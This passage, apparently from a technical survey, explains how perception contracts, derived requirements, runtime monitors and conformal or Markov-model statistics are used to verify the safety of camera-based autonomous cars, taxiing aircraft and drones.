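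One resulting tree adds the error in the offset, in metres, to the error in the heading, in radians. If the sum is below 0.163, the tree accepts the estimate as long as the heading error is below 0.132 radians (about 7.6°). A person can follow this test but would be unlikely to come up with it, and Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand.

These contracts can make test drives more informative. A car that misjudges its position on a dry road at low speed may still stay in its lane, so testers who check only the car's behavior will miss the error. Comparing the position estimate with the contract reveals the error if it would have been dangerous at another speed the contract covers.

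### Contracts for landing an aircraft

Hsieh and colleagues fixed the conditions in advance and accepted whatever agreement resulted. In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues instead chose the agreement they wanted and searched for the conditions under which the system would be safe.

The simulated aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 km away at 10 m/s, descending at 3°. A neural network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and standard geometry turns them into an estimate of the aircraft's position and orientation. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, and it must abandon the landing if it leaves them. The environmental conditions are the ambient light's brightness, from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the sun's angle.

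The algorithm first learns a contract that covers a chosen share of the module's estimates. It then calculates every position the aircraft could reach if the module reported anything the contract allows. There are three possible outcomes:

- If all those positions lie inside the boxes, the contract is correct and the search ends.
- If at some moment they all lie outside, the algorithm reports a counterexample.
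- If only some lie outside, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates are poor, and learns a new contract.

The module has to conform to the contract in every state the aircraft will reach, but nobody knows those states until the analysis is complete. Li and colleagues avoid this apparent circularity by testing conformance over a region large enough that it is sure to contain those states, then using the contract to prove that the aircraft stays in a much smaller region.

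For aircraft that started at a height of 118 to 122 m, the algorithm found a correct contract after 12 rounds. The contract covered 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates, enough to conclude with 99.9% confidence that the true share was at least 90%. For starting heights of 100 to 140 m, the algorithm found a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from that group of states left the boxes.

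The search also revealed a weakness that people might not have guessed. In normal daylight, the module failed at certain sun angles because glare washed out the runway. In dimmer light, the same angles helped because the sun made up for the missing brightness. A limit on brightness alone would have been wrong in both cases.

In 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions, the aircraft always stayed inside the boxes. In ten landings under the rejected conditions, it left them eight times. The contract had evidently separated good conditions from bad ones, but the safety proof didn't strictly apply to the successful landings, because 29,590 of roughly 30,000 estimates obeyed the contract and about 14 per landing violated it. In one landing, the aircraft left the region the analysis had calculated but remained inside the boxes.

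Li and colleagues also applied the method to a second, harder system, a drone flying through a series of gates in fog and changing light. Its perception was so sensitive that they aimed for a conformance of only 70%, and the contract covered 72.4% of the samples. All 20 test flights under the accepted conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20 under other conditions failed. The drone's estimates also depend on earlier images, so the same position can produce different estimates on different routes. The researchers therefore sampled along the planned route. On the test flights, 93.6% of the estimates satisfied the contract.

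Removing conditions limits the result to the remaining light levels, so somebody has to measure the light before the aircraft commits to landing. The result also assumes that the images in use resemble the sampled ones, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

### From staying safe to returning to course

An invariant keeps an aircraft within bounds but doesn't require it to return to its course after a disturbance. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adds that requirement using a Lyapunov function V(s), which measures how far the system is from its target. The definition of conformance stays the same, but correctness now requires V to fall for every estimate in M(s) whenever the aircraft is outside the target region.

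For the landing aircraft, V combines the squared position error with a term for the orientation error. Within the target region, the aircraft is at most about 3.6 m from its planned path. A program called CROWN divides the states into small cells and calculates an upper limit on V's rate of change in each. If the limit is negative everywhere outside the target region, the contract is correct. Otherwise the algorithm narrows the conditions and tries again.

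Li and colleagues applied this method to simulated images and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. The method found a contract and a set of acceptable conditions for both sets of images. The Google Earth images look more like real runways, but the researchers still added the light and snow by computer and did not test the method in flight.

### Proof for the policy, samples for the module

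In all this work, researchers analyse correctness mathematically and only sample conformance:

| Work | Evidence for correctness | Evidence for conformance |
|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues, lane and crop rows | Optimisation, then a program verifier | Share of test images in each cell, above 90% at best |
| Astorga and colleagues, lane and crop rows | Solver finds no counterexample | Tests on simulated images |
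| Li and colleagues, landing (2023) | Calculation of all reachable states | 92.4% of about 40,000 samples |
| Li and colleagues, drone (2023) | Calculation of all reachable states | 72.4% of samples |
| Li and colleagues, landing (2025) | Upper limits on the change in V | Samples, with a chosen target share |

The proofs of correctness have limits too. They rely on a model of the vehicle's motion, so a skid that the model leaves out can invalidate them. The solver that Astorga and colleagues used also sometimes returned false counterexamples because of rounding and approximated trigonometry. When it returned only false ones, they treated the contract as safe, though they acknowledge that they hadn't technically proved it safe in those cases.

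Conformance is the harder problem, since a proof would have to cover every image the camera might record. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) addresses part of this problem. It takes a three-dimensional computer model of a scene, made of many small coloured blobs, and calculates upper and lower limits for each pixel over a range of camera positions. If a verifier could carry those limits through the perception network, it could prove conformance for that scene. The proof would not cover changes to the scene, such as new roadworks, and the network would still have to be small enough to verify.

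*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) presents a method that builds a model of the perception module's errors from samples, derives a safety guarantee from that model, and then checks whether the guarantee still applies in a new environment. Engineers who had tested the braking car's perception module in summer would have to check it again on winter roads before relying on its contract there.

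## Deriving perception requirements from the policy

The contract that Hsieh and colleagues fitted to the lane-keeping car depended on camera images and excluded many safe estimates. Another method needs no images. It uses the readable policy and a model of the dynamics to calculate the loosest requirement on the perception module that keeps the system safe.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, comes from software verification. Engineers often cannot check a large program all at once, so they check one part under an assumption about the rest, then check that the rest satisfies the assumption. In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu traces the method to work by Jones in 1983 and Pnueli in 1985.

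For a camera-based system, the policy π and the dynamics F form one part, and the camera and the perception module g form the other. Let P be the safety requirement on the whole system and A an assumption about the estimates. A proof of P then needs two premises:

- ⟨A⟩ π, F ⟨P⟩: the policy and dynamics satisfy P whenever the estimates satisfy A.
- ⟨true⟩ g ⟨A⟩: the perception module satisfies A under all conditions.

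These premises play the same roles as correctness and conformance in a perception contract. The difficulty lies in choosing A, since a strict assumption rejects good modules and a lax one doesn't protect P. The weakest assumption, A_w, avoids both problems. For every perception module g,

g satisfies A_w if and only if the whole system satisfies P.

If a module fails A_w, the system can therefore violate P, but failing the lane-keeping car's contract doesn't imply that a violation is possible. According to *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), a weakest assumption exists for any part with finitely many states, and an algorithm can construct it.

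Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) took a different approach in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, an early proposal for neural perception. They considered a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. Their contract for the brakes required the car to stop within three seconds if the network reports red. The contract for the network had to describe its inputs, so they proposed grouping similar training images that share a label, then proving that the network gives the same label to every image within a certain distance of the group's centre.

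They had proved 177 such regions for a network that advises drones how to avoid collisions, but for 52 of them the proof ruled out only particular wrong labels. That network takes five numbers as input, whereas a colour photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million. An image outside every region would also have no guarantee. The later method avoids the problem by describing only the module's outputs.

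### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and must not point more than 35° away from it.

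The researchers divided each feature into three bands. The aircraft counts as centred within 2.7 m of the line and as pointing straight within about 11.7° of it. The policy then has nine rules:

| Estimated position | Pointing left | Pointing straight | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of centre | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centred | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right of centre | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

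The dynamics model is just as simple. A turn changes the heading by one band. If the aircraft then points to one side, it moves one band towards that side. The aircraft breaks the safety requirement if it moves beyond the outer band or turns further towards the side it already points to.

Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked the system with perfect estimates, which would expose any faults in the policy itself, and found none. A reader can confirm by hand that, with perfect estimates, the policy brings the aircraft back to the centre, pointing straight, in at most three steps from any of the nine combinations of position and heading.

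They then assumed that the network could report anything, and derived the requirement in six steps:

1. **Combine the known parts.** Join the policy and the dynamics into one state machine in which any estimate can follow any true position. Add an error state for leaving the taxiway or turning too far.
2. **Hide the internal signals.** Keep the true positions and the estimates, and hide the steering commands.
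3. **Propagate the error backwards.** If the aircraft is right of centre and an estimate triggers a right turn, the aircraft leaves the taxiway before the network can report again. Mark that estimate as leading to the error.
4. **Merge states that look alike.** If the visible signals fit several states, treat these as one. If any of them is an error, the merged state is an error too.
5. **Fill the gaps.** Place no restriction on sequences that the model can never produce.
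6. **Delete the error state**, along with every transition into it.

The remaining paths are the allowed sequences of estimates. No step uses an image or any information about the network's accuracy.

### Which errors are harmless

The nine possible estimates form three groups of three, one for each steering command. Confusing two estimates in the same group has no effect on the aircraft, but confusing estimates from different groups matters in some places.

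For example, suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 m right of the line and points more than 11.7° to the right. Only a left turn is safe, so the network must report one of three things:

- right of centre and pointing right, which is the truth
- right of centre and pointing straight
- centred and pointing right

If the aircraft is 7.9 m right of the line and points 30° to the right, an estimate of 0 m and 12° is acceptable despite errors of 7.9 m and 18°. If the aircraft is 2.8 m to the right and points 12° to the right, an estimate of 2.6 m and 11° is unacceptable, even though it is off by only 20 cm and 1°. Both estimated values fall in the middle bands, so the policy steers straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway in the model.

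Păsăreanu and colleagues call this a local specification. The aircraft can reach seven true situations in the model, and their algorithm produces a specification for six of them. It produces none for an aircraft that is centred and pointing straight, because every estimate is safe there. Engineers can test these requirements on single labelled images. The researchers also published the network's error rates on 11,108 images. If errors in distance and heading are independent, as their own model assumes, those rates give the following results:

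| True situation | Safe commands | Estimate in the right bands | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred, straight | Any | 65% | 100% |
| Centred, pointing left | Right or straight | 92% | 99.8% |
| Centred, pointing right | Left or straight | 50% | 90% |
| Left of centre, straight | Right or straight | 22% | 99% |
| Right of centre, straight | Left or straight | 41% | 88% |
| Left of centre, pointing left | Right | 31% | 97% |
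| Right of centre, pointing right | Left | 31% | 74% |

The last column shows that most of the network's errors away from the centre line are harmless under this policy, although the network scores very poorly there in the third column. Its serious weakness is when the aircraft is drifting to the right, where one estimate in four is unsafe. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, suggest that the network may do worse when the aircraft points right because of the camera's position, and that training on more such scenarios could help.

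The local requirements are stricter than the weakest assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a module meeting every local requirement also satisfies the weakest assumption, but the converse is false. For example, a module that ignores the camera and always reports "centred, straight" satisfies the weakest assumption, because the aircraft starts in that position, the policy goes straight, and nothing in the model pushes the aircraft off course. On a real taxiway, a crosswind could blow the aircraft onto the grass. The module fails the local requirement for an aircraft that is right of centre and pointing right, because it still reports "centred, straight".

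### A monitor that uses only estimates

During taxiing, the system doesn't know the aircraft's true position, only the network's estimates of it, so Păsăreanu and colleagues derived a second assumption that refers only to estimates. It can run as a monitor, a small program that compares each new estimate with the allowed sequences. If the estimate is not allowed, the monitor puts the system into a safe state, for example by stopping the aircraft. Unlike shielding, which checks the controller's actions, the monitor can intervene before the controller acts on a bad estimate.

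Suppose the aircraft is centred and pointing straight, but the network reports that it points left. The policy turns right. The monitor allows this, because the aircraft is still on the taxiway afterwards, now right of centre and pointing right. From there only a left turn is safe. If the network next reports "centred, straight", the monitor intervenes, although the same report would have been acceptable one step earlier.

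The monitor can calculate the aircraft's true position from its starting point and a model of how each command moves it. This method is called dead reckoning. The result is only as accurate as the model, since no measurement corrects it.

An assumption based only on estimates is generally stricter than one that also uses true positions. If wind could leave the aircraft in either of two bands after a turn, the monitor couldn't determine which, so it would have to reject every estimate that is unsafe in either band. For some systems, no assumption based only on estimates can guarantee safety. In the taxiing model, relying only on estimates doesn't make the assumption stricter, because each command has exactly one outcome.

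The monitors are small. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distance from the centre line into more and more bands, keeping three for the heading:

| Distance bands | States in policy and dynamics | States in the monitor | Time to derive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 seconds |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 seconds |

With three bands, the monitor has seven states, one for each true situation in the earlier table. An overseer could check a monitor of this size by hand and compare it with the policy.

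The researchers used PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, to confirm that the monitored aircraft never leaves the taxiway or turns too far. They also calculated how often the monitor would have to intervene. The chance that the network violates the assumption approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, but more slowly for the more accurate of the two networks they compared.

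With the published error rates and three bands, the chance is about 8% after two estimates and 49% after ten. Most violations begin with a permitted mistake. When the aircraft is centred and pointing straight, the network triggers a needless right turn 29% of the time, which puts the aircraft in the situation where the network is least reliable. The monitor keeps the aircraft safe mainly by stopping it, so an airport could hardly use this network and monitor as they stand.

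### What the derivation takes for granted

The model's bands are coarse, so in the three-band version a single right turn moves a centred aircraft at least into the next band, however small the real movement. In their companion study, Păsăreanu and colleagues use five narrower bands, and a turn moves the aircraft by exactly one band. The modelled movement therefore depends on the width of the bands as well as on the aircraft.

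A monitor that predicts the aircraft's position in coarse bands can reject accurate estimates. If a real right turn leaves the aircraft 1 m right of the line and pointing 5° to the right, the correct report is "centred, straight". But the monitor has calculated that the aircraft is in the right-hand band, so it intervenes. Finer bands reduce this problem only if the model of the dynamics also matches the aircraft's real movements.

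Wrong dynamics can also leave gaps in the requirements. In the three-band model, the aircraft never reaches the left-hand band while pointing right, so the algorithm derives no local requirement for that situation. If a gust put a real aircraft in that situation, a right turn would still break the heading limit, but no requirement would rule out the estimates that trigger the turn.

Designers also have to choose carefully which states to mark as errors. The algorithm passes the error back through changes in the true position but not through earlier estimates. If the designer of the braking car marked only collisions as errors, a monitor built this way would raise an alarm only at the last frame before impact. To get a useful warning, the designer would have to mark every state where the gap is shorter than the stopping distance.

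*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists checks that generated specifications need, including whether anything can satisfy them and whether they match the system's observed behaviour. The second check could reveal that a real aircraft turns less sharply than it does in the model.

Even with a perfect model, the method establishes only the first premise of the proof. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider the second premise infeasible to prove, for the same reasons that conformance to a contract is hard to prove. Error rates from one set of images may not carry over to another. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet's heading estimates were 91% accurate on bright images but only 54% accurate on dark ones, so the chance of meeting the same requirement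 depends on the lighting.

### Using the requirement in training

Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest, as future work, training the network to meet the local requirements rather than to report the exact position. The network would have more freedom, which might make it safer. Two other groups have trained perception modules on the consequences of the modules' errors, though neither used a weakest assumption.

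In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) calculated the risk of each perception error in each state, meaning the future cost the error leads to under a given controller. They added this risk to the training loss and used it to generate more training images for states where errors matter most.

Corso and colleagues tested both techniques on a simulated camera system that detects and avoids other aircraft. In 1,000 encounters that would all have ended in a near collision without avoidance, the two techniques together cut near collisions by 37% compared with ordinary training. The extra images alone cut them by 33%. The researchers say that the method does not guarantee safety.

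Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned an object detector in a driving simulator. They scored each drive for violations of rules against collisions, insufficient distance, needless braking and lack of progress. Their controller was readable, and they proved that, under some conditions, it breaks none of these rules if it receives the true positions. In fog, the total violation score was 129 for a detector trained only on these rules and 479 for one trained only on detection accuracy.

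In clear weather, the detector trained on the rules was more accurate for vehicles ahead in the same lane (84% against 54%) but less accurate for other objects (58% against 66%). This tradeoff suits the controller, which responds only to objects in its lane, but it would be unsuitable if engineers later added a rule for changing lanes.

This kind of training can also make features less faithful to their names. In an example from Corso and colleagues, a motor keeps a pendulum upright. When the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, an output of 0.4 is less risky than an output of 0, because the motor still pushes the right way. Adding risk to the loss therefore rewards the module for exaggerating the lean, just as joint training could reward the braking car's module for understating the gap on wet roads. Training on the local taxiing requirements would have a similar effect, since a network could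 output "centred, pointing right" whenever a left turn was needed. This would be a reasoning shortcut, and it could become unsafe if someone edited the policy.

Generating more images for risky states avoids this problem because training still compares each estimate with the true value. It also produced most of the improvement in the aircraft experiment. An overseer who wants to keep the policy readable therefore loses little by using the derived requirement only to choose training data and tests, and not to change the loss.

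### Using the requirement in certification

The industrial partner in the taxiing study already uses the local specifications to help derive requirements for the network. Aviation standards are moving in a compatible direction. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, says that system-level requirements should guide the learned component's performance and data quality. It also says the underlying difficulty is that nobody can trace a trained network's internal design directly to its intended functions.

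A derived requirement would supply part of that link, because an inspector could trace each forbidden estimate to a rule in the policy and a movement of the aircraft. However, the presentation does not call for weakest assumptions. The first issue of the standard would cover only models trained on labelled data before use and would exclude functions in the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels. In August 2025, the committee planned to publish that issue in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026.

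## Statistical evidence that a contract holds

Since engineers cannot prove that a large network meets its contract, they run the system many times, measure the true state alongside the network's estimates, and calculate how likely the next run is to break the contract. The calculation is valid only if the next run resembles the measured ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound on the next one, without any model of how the errors arise. Suppose engineers record N approaches of the braking car to an obstacle and give each approach a score, such as the largest error in the estimated gap. They choose an acceptable risk α, say 5%. (This α is a probability, unlike the map α used for reasoning shortcuts.) They then sort the scores from smallest to largest, and their bound is the score in position

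k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 approaches and a 5% risk, k is 95, so the bound is the fifth-largest score. The next approach will score no higher than the bound with a probability of at least 95%.

This works if the old scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the N + 1 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds regardless of the network's accuracy, though a poor network gets a large bound.

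If k is greater than N, there is no bound. At a 5% risk, engineers therefore need at least 19 approaches, and with exactly 19 the bound is the largest score.

The readable policy helps engineers choose a good score. The braking contract restricts only the estimate in the one frame taken at a true gap of 25 to 27 m. Engineers can use that estimate as the score and pass the module if the estimates from all 19 test approaches are 30 m or less. The chance that a module passes and then violates the contract on the next approach is at most 5%. That is far too high for a car, and lowering it to one in 20,000 would require 19,999 approaches without a violation.

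The 5% is also an average over lucky and unlucky sets of test approaches. If the approaches are independent, there is a 14% chance (0.9^19) that a bound based on 19 of them has a true risk above 10%. Engineers who want to be 95% sure that the true risk is at most 5% need 59 approaches, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this stricter kind of guarantee and notes that it requires the scores to be independent, not just exchangeable.

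### The cost of time

The lane-keeping car acts on every estimate, so a bound on one frame isn't enough. Suppose a run has 100 steps and engineers accept a 5% risk that at least one error during the run exceeds its bound. They could calculate a separate bound for each step and add up the risks, which allows each step a risk of 0.05%. With data from N runs, a bound at that level exists only if N + 1 is at least 1/0.0005, so they need at least 1,999 runs.

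If they instead use each run's largest error as its score, 19 runs are enough. Errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, since only whole runs have to be exchangeable. The drawback is that the same bound has to cover every moment of a run, including the worst. If the error is usually 5 cm but reaches 50 cm in one bend of every run, the bound is at least 50 cm on the straight as well.

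In 2024, Cleaveland and others published a method that rescales the errors at each time step before taking the largest, so that steps with typically small errors get tighter bounds. It works well if the size of the errors depends on the time step. But camera blur depends on the car's speed, and bad laser reflections depend on its heading, regardless of the time step.

### Bounds that depend on the state

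Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, therefore calculated a separate bound for each region of the state space. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to regions in several dimensions. It has five steps:

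1. Record runs of the system under its actual policy, with true states and estimates.
2. Use some of the runs to divide the state space into M regions.
3. For each remaining run, record the largest error in each region the run visits.
4. Calculate a conformal bound for each region from these errors, with a risk αᵢ. The risks of all the regions add up to α.
5. Calculate every state the system could reach if no error ever exceeded the bound for the current region.

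The last step is called reachability analysis. With probability at least 1 − α, every error in a new run stays within its region's bound, so the system stays within the calculated states. The number of runs required now depends on the number of regions rather than steps. Seven regions that share a 5% risk equally need at least 139 runs each.

Using separate error bounds for different regions can give a tighter limit on the car's offset, as in the simplified lane-keeper d' = d − 0.1 · d̂. Suppose cars start up to 40 cm off centre, and the estimate is wrong by up to 15 cm when the car is more than 20 cm off centre and by up to 5 cm otherwise. With a single bound of 15 cm, the analysis can never rule out an offset of 15 cm. With two regions, it first shows that every car comes within 20 cm of the centre, where the smaller bound applies and the largest possible offset shrinks towards 5 cm.

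Geng and colleagues choose the regions with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random divisions of the state space into boxes, keeps the better half, and combines and randomly alters those to refill the population. After 100 rounds, it returns the best division. A division scores well if the bounds are low in boxes that the system visits often and early in a run, since early errors have the most time to grow. In the later version, the algorithm also adjusts how much risk each box gets, whereas Waite and colleagues gave every box the same share.

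Geng and colleagues merge each box that no run has visited with the neighbouring box that has the lowest bound, and call this an initial approach. The choice is optimistic about the states in the unvisited boxes, and there is no data to support it.

The method was tested on two systems. The first was Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from an image. The second was a one-tenth-scale model racing car that used a laser scanner to take a corner. The target was 95% for both, and the table compares the settings that gave the smallest sets of reachable states.

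| | State-dependent bounds | Time-based bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car: total width of reachable ranges | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Mountain car: test runs within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: reachable area | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: guaranteed distance from the wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car: test runs within the bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |
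| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

For the mountain car, seven regions reduced the reachable ranges by 21% but took five times as long to analyse. With only two regions, the ranges were wider than with any of the time-based settings. For the racing car, the gains were only about half a percent in area and a centimetre at the wall.

The mountain car's controller is a neural network, but the racing car's policy is readable. It adds the estimated heading error to the estimated distance error and steers 15° one way or the other, depending on the sign of the sum. This short rule is hard to analyse because whenever the possible sums include zero, the car might steer either way and the program has to follow both branches. Geng and colleagues merged similar branches to keep the number below 300. Lowering the limit to 25 cut the analysis time from 213 hours to 49, but it also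 reduced the guaranteed distance from the wall to 9 cm.

### Models with a range for each probability

For a detector that either sees an obstacle or misses it, researchers use a Markov model rather than a bound on error, because a miss has no size to bound. The model lists the possible states and the probability of moving from one to another. For the braking car, the states could be 5 m bands of distance, each with its own probability of detection.

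A perception module's exact error rates are unknown. If a module misses an obstacle in 10 of 100 frames, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. Even with no misses in 100 frames, the interval extends up to 3.6%. An interval Markov decision process includes the whole range, and a program such as PRISM can find the worst combination of probabilities within the ranges. With 10 misses in 100 frames, the probability of three misses in a row lies between 0.01% and 0.55%, while the plain estimate of 10% gives 0.1%.

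That calculation assumes misses are independent once the distance is known, so its range excludes the 8.1% calculated earlier for misses that mostly carry over to the next frame. More data would narrow the range without correcting that assumption, so the designer has to make the probability of a miss in the model also depend on earlier misses.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that the chance of a detection also changes within a distance band, so a confidence interval for the band's average may not include the chance at the band's far end. They fit a smooth curve to the detection data, measure how much the curve changes across each band, and widen the interval by that amount at both ends. Wide bands contain more data, which narrows their confidence intervals, but those intervals must then be widened more.

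Their test resembles the braking example. In the CARLA simulator, a car approaches a parked Toyota Prius and detects it with YOLO11, a neural object detector. The policy compares the time to collision and a measure of spare braking distance with their respective thresholds. It brakes lightly if one value is below its threshold and fully if both are. To build the model, the researchers collected 181,000 frames at a constant 6 m/s. They then ran the complete system 500 times, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, and the car crashed in 330 of the runs.

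The method's range for the chance of a safe run contained the measured rate at every band width tested. The range from a model that used plain frequencies never contained it. Without the extra widening, the method's range contained the measured rate only for narrow bands. In a companion test with a made-up detector, the ranges were quite loose for wide bands, which made them less useful because a loose range rules out fewer possible rates.

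The guarantee also assumes that the fitted curve captures how much detection varies within a band. The researchers say this largely held in their tests, but they did not prove it. The guarantee further assumes that detection depends on distance and not on speed, although they collected the data at less than a third of the test speed.

A reader of this policy could have found a fault without statistics. The car brakes only while it detects the obstacle, so every missed frame releases the brakes. This may account for some of the 330 crashes. The earlier braking rule avoids the fault by keeping the brakes on.

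### A separate model for each condition

An average over several conditions can be wrong for all of them. Watson and colleagues showed this with TaxiNet, a taxiing network that estimates an aircraft's heading much more accurately from bright images than from dark ones. They built a Markov model for each kind of lighting and joined the models into sequences of 20 steps each. The table gives the worst-case probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far, if it starts centred and straight at least 90% of the time.

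| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled data | Pooled data | 30.7% |

The pooled model treats the lighting as if it were drawn at random at every step, so it overstates the risk tenfold on a bright day and understates it by almost half in the dark. An overseer with separate figures for each lighting condition could allow taxiing only in daylight, but even then the network's 3% chance of failure in 40 steps is too high.

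If nobody knows the order of conditions in advance, Watson and colleagues use a rule that covers any order. Suppose that, whenever the starting probabilities meet some requirement, each scenario has a failure chance of at most ε and leaves the surviving aircraft meeting the same requirement. Then the chance of failure over k scenarios is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

For bright lighting alone, ε can be 1%, and the limit reaches 9.6% after ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark lighting, the ε found was 30.6%, so the limit reaches 67% after only three scenarios.

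These models use plain frequencies instead of ranges, so they leave out the uncertainty that Cleaveland and colleagues measured. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the absolute figures because the models are coarse. Their method also needs a list of distinct conditions, but some conditions, such as dusk, fall between categories like bright and dark.

### The nested guarantee

Peper, Miao and colleagues go a step further in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* by measuring how well a model built under one set of conditions, E, fits a new set, E'. Their guarantee has three parts:

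- **Building the model:** with confidence 1 − α, the ranges in an interval Markov model contain the true probabilities under E.
- **Checking safety:** if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β. PRISM calculates this figure.
- **Checking the new conditions:** given fresh data from E', the true probabilities there lie within the old ranges with probability 1 − γ.

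An overseer can then say with confidence 1 − γ that the new conditions fit the model. If they do, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

The third part uses Bayesian statistics. The calculation starts by treating all possible probabilities as equally plausible, updates them with the new data, and measures how much of the updated distribution falls inside the old ranges. Take the detector with a miss rate between 4.9% and 17.6% in summer, and suppose engineers record 100 frames in winter:

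| Misses in 100 winter frames | Confidence that winter fits the summer range |
|---|---|
| 10 | Over 95% |
| 20 | About 24% |
| 30 | About 0.1% |

If the confidence is 24% and the summer model guarantees safety in 99% of runs, the overseer can count on safety in only about 24% of winter runs (0.24 × 0.99). The real figure may be much higher, but the model provides no evidence that it is.

In the main experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. It always succeeded under unchanged conditions, and the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four trials. The researchers then added a constant error of 2.45 to 3 units to the estimates, on a field 12 units wide. The success rate fell to between 50.5% and 2.5%, and the confidence was 0.0000 in all ten trials.

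The separation between familiar and new conditions is perfect, but the task was easy. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they couldn't conclusively classify those conditions as familiar or new, yet an overseer most needs help with moderate changes such as light rain. Confidence also never reached 0.8, even in familiar conditions.

The reported confidence is also the median over all states, so almost half the states may fit worse. Peper and colleagues chose the median because states with little data would otherwise lower the figure. For the braking car, whose contract depends on one frame at 25 to 27 m, the median could be good even if the contract failed completely at that distance. An overseer who has read the policy would check that distance separately, and the researchers suggest concentrating on the states that matter most in the safety calculation.

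The safety figure also depends heavily on the grid. Reducing the width of the grid squares from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed chance of success from 3.6% to 99.98% for the same agent. On the mountain car, the reported guarantee of 99.91% applies to selected starting states, including one where the car is a few steps from the goal and moving at top speed.

### When conditions change

None of these numbers is guaranteed if new runs differ from the old ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that no method can guarantee coverage (the share of new cases that fall within the bound) under arbitrary new conditions. Coverage drops by at most the total variation distance between old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. At a distance of 0.2, a 95% bound still holds at least 75% of the time. But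 that distance is impractical to estimate for data such as camera images.

The limit can also be too pessimistic to be useful. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the limit guarantees nothing. In that example, a less demanding measure of difference, which compares only the shares of scores below each threshold, still supports a 90% guarantee.

A test can detect that conditions have changed without measuring how much harm the change does. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but their results had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage. The tasks didn't involve cameras, but a test that responds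 equally to harmless and disastrous changes would be a poor guide for a car too.

One repair is to give more weight to old runs that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains that this works if the weights are right and only the mix of inputs has changed. If the inputs are scenes, more dark images would meet the second condition, but a dirty lens that makes the same scene look different would not. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, instead recalibrate on unlabeled new images, using the model's guesses as labels. This recovered some of the lost coverage on small standard images but made the prediction sets larger.

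Geng and colleagues describe their mountain-car test as one of distribution shift because they blurred the images after training the network. But they also used blurred images to calibrate the bounds. Their result shows that conformal bounds can hold for a network used outside its training conditions, provided that someone first recalibrates them for the new conditions.

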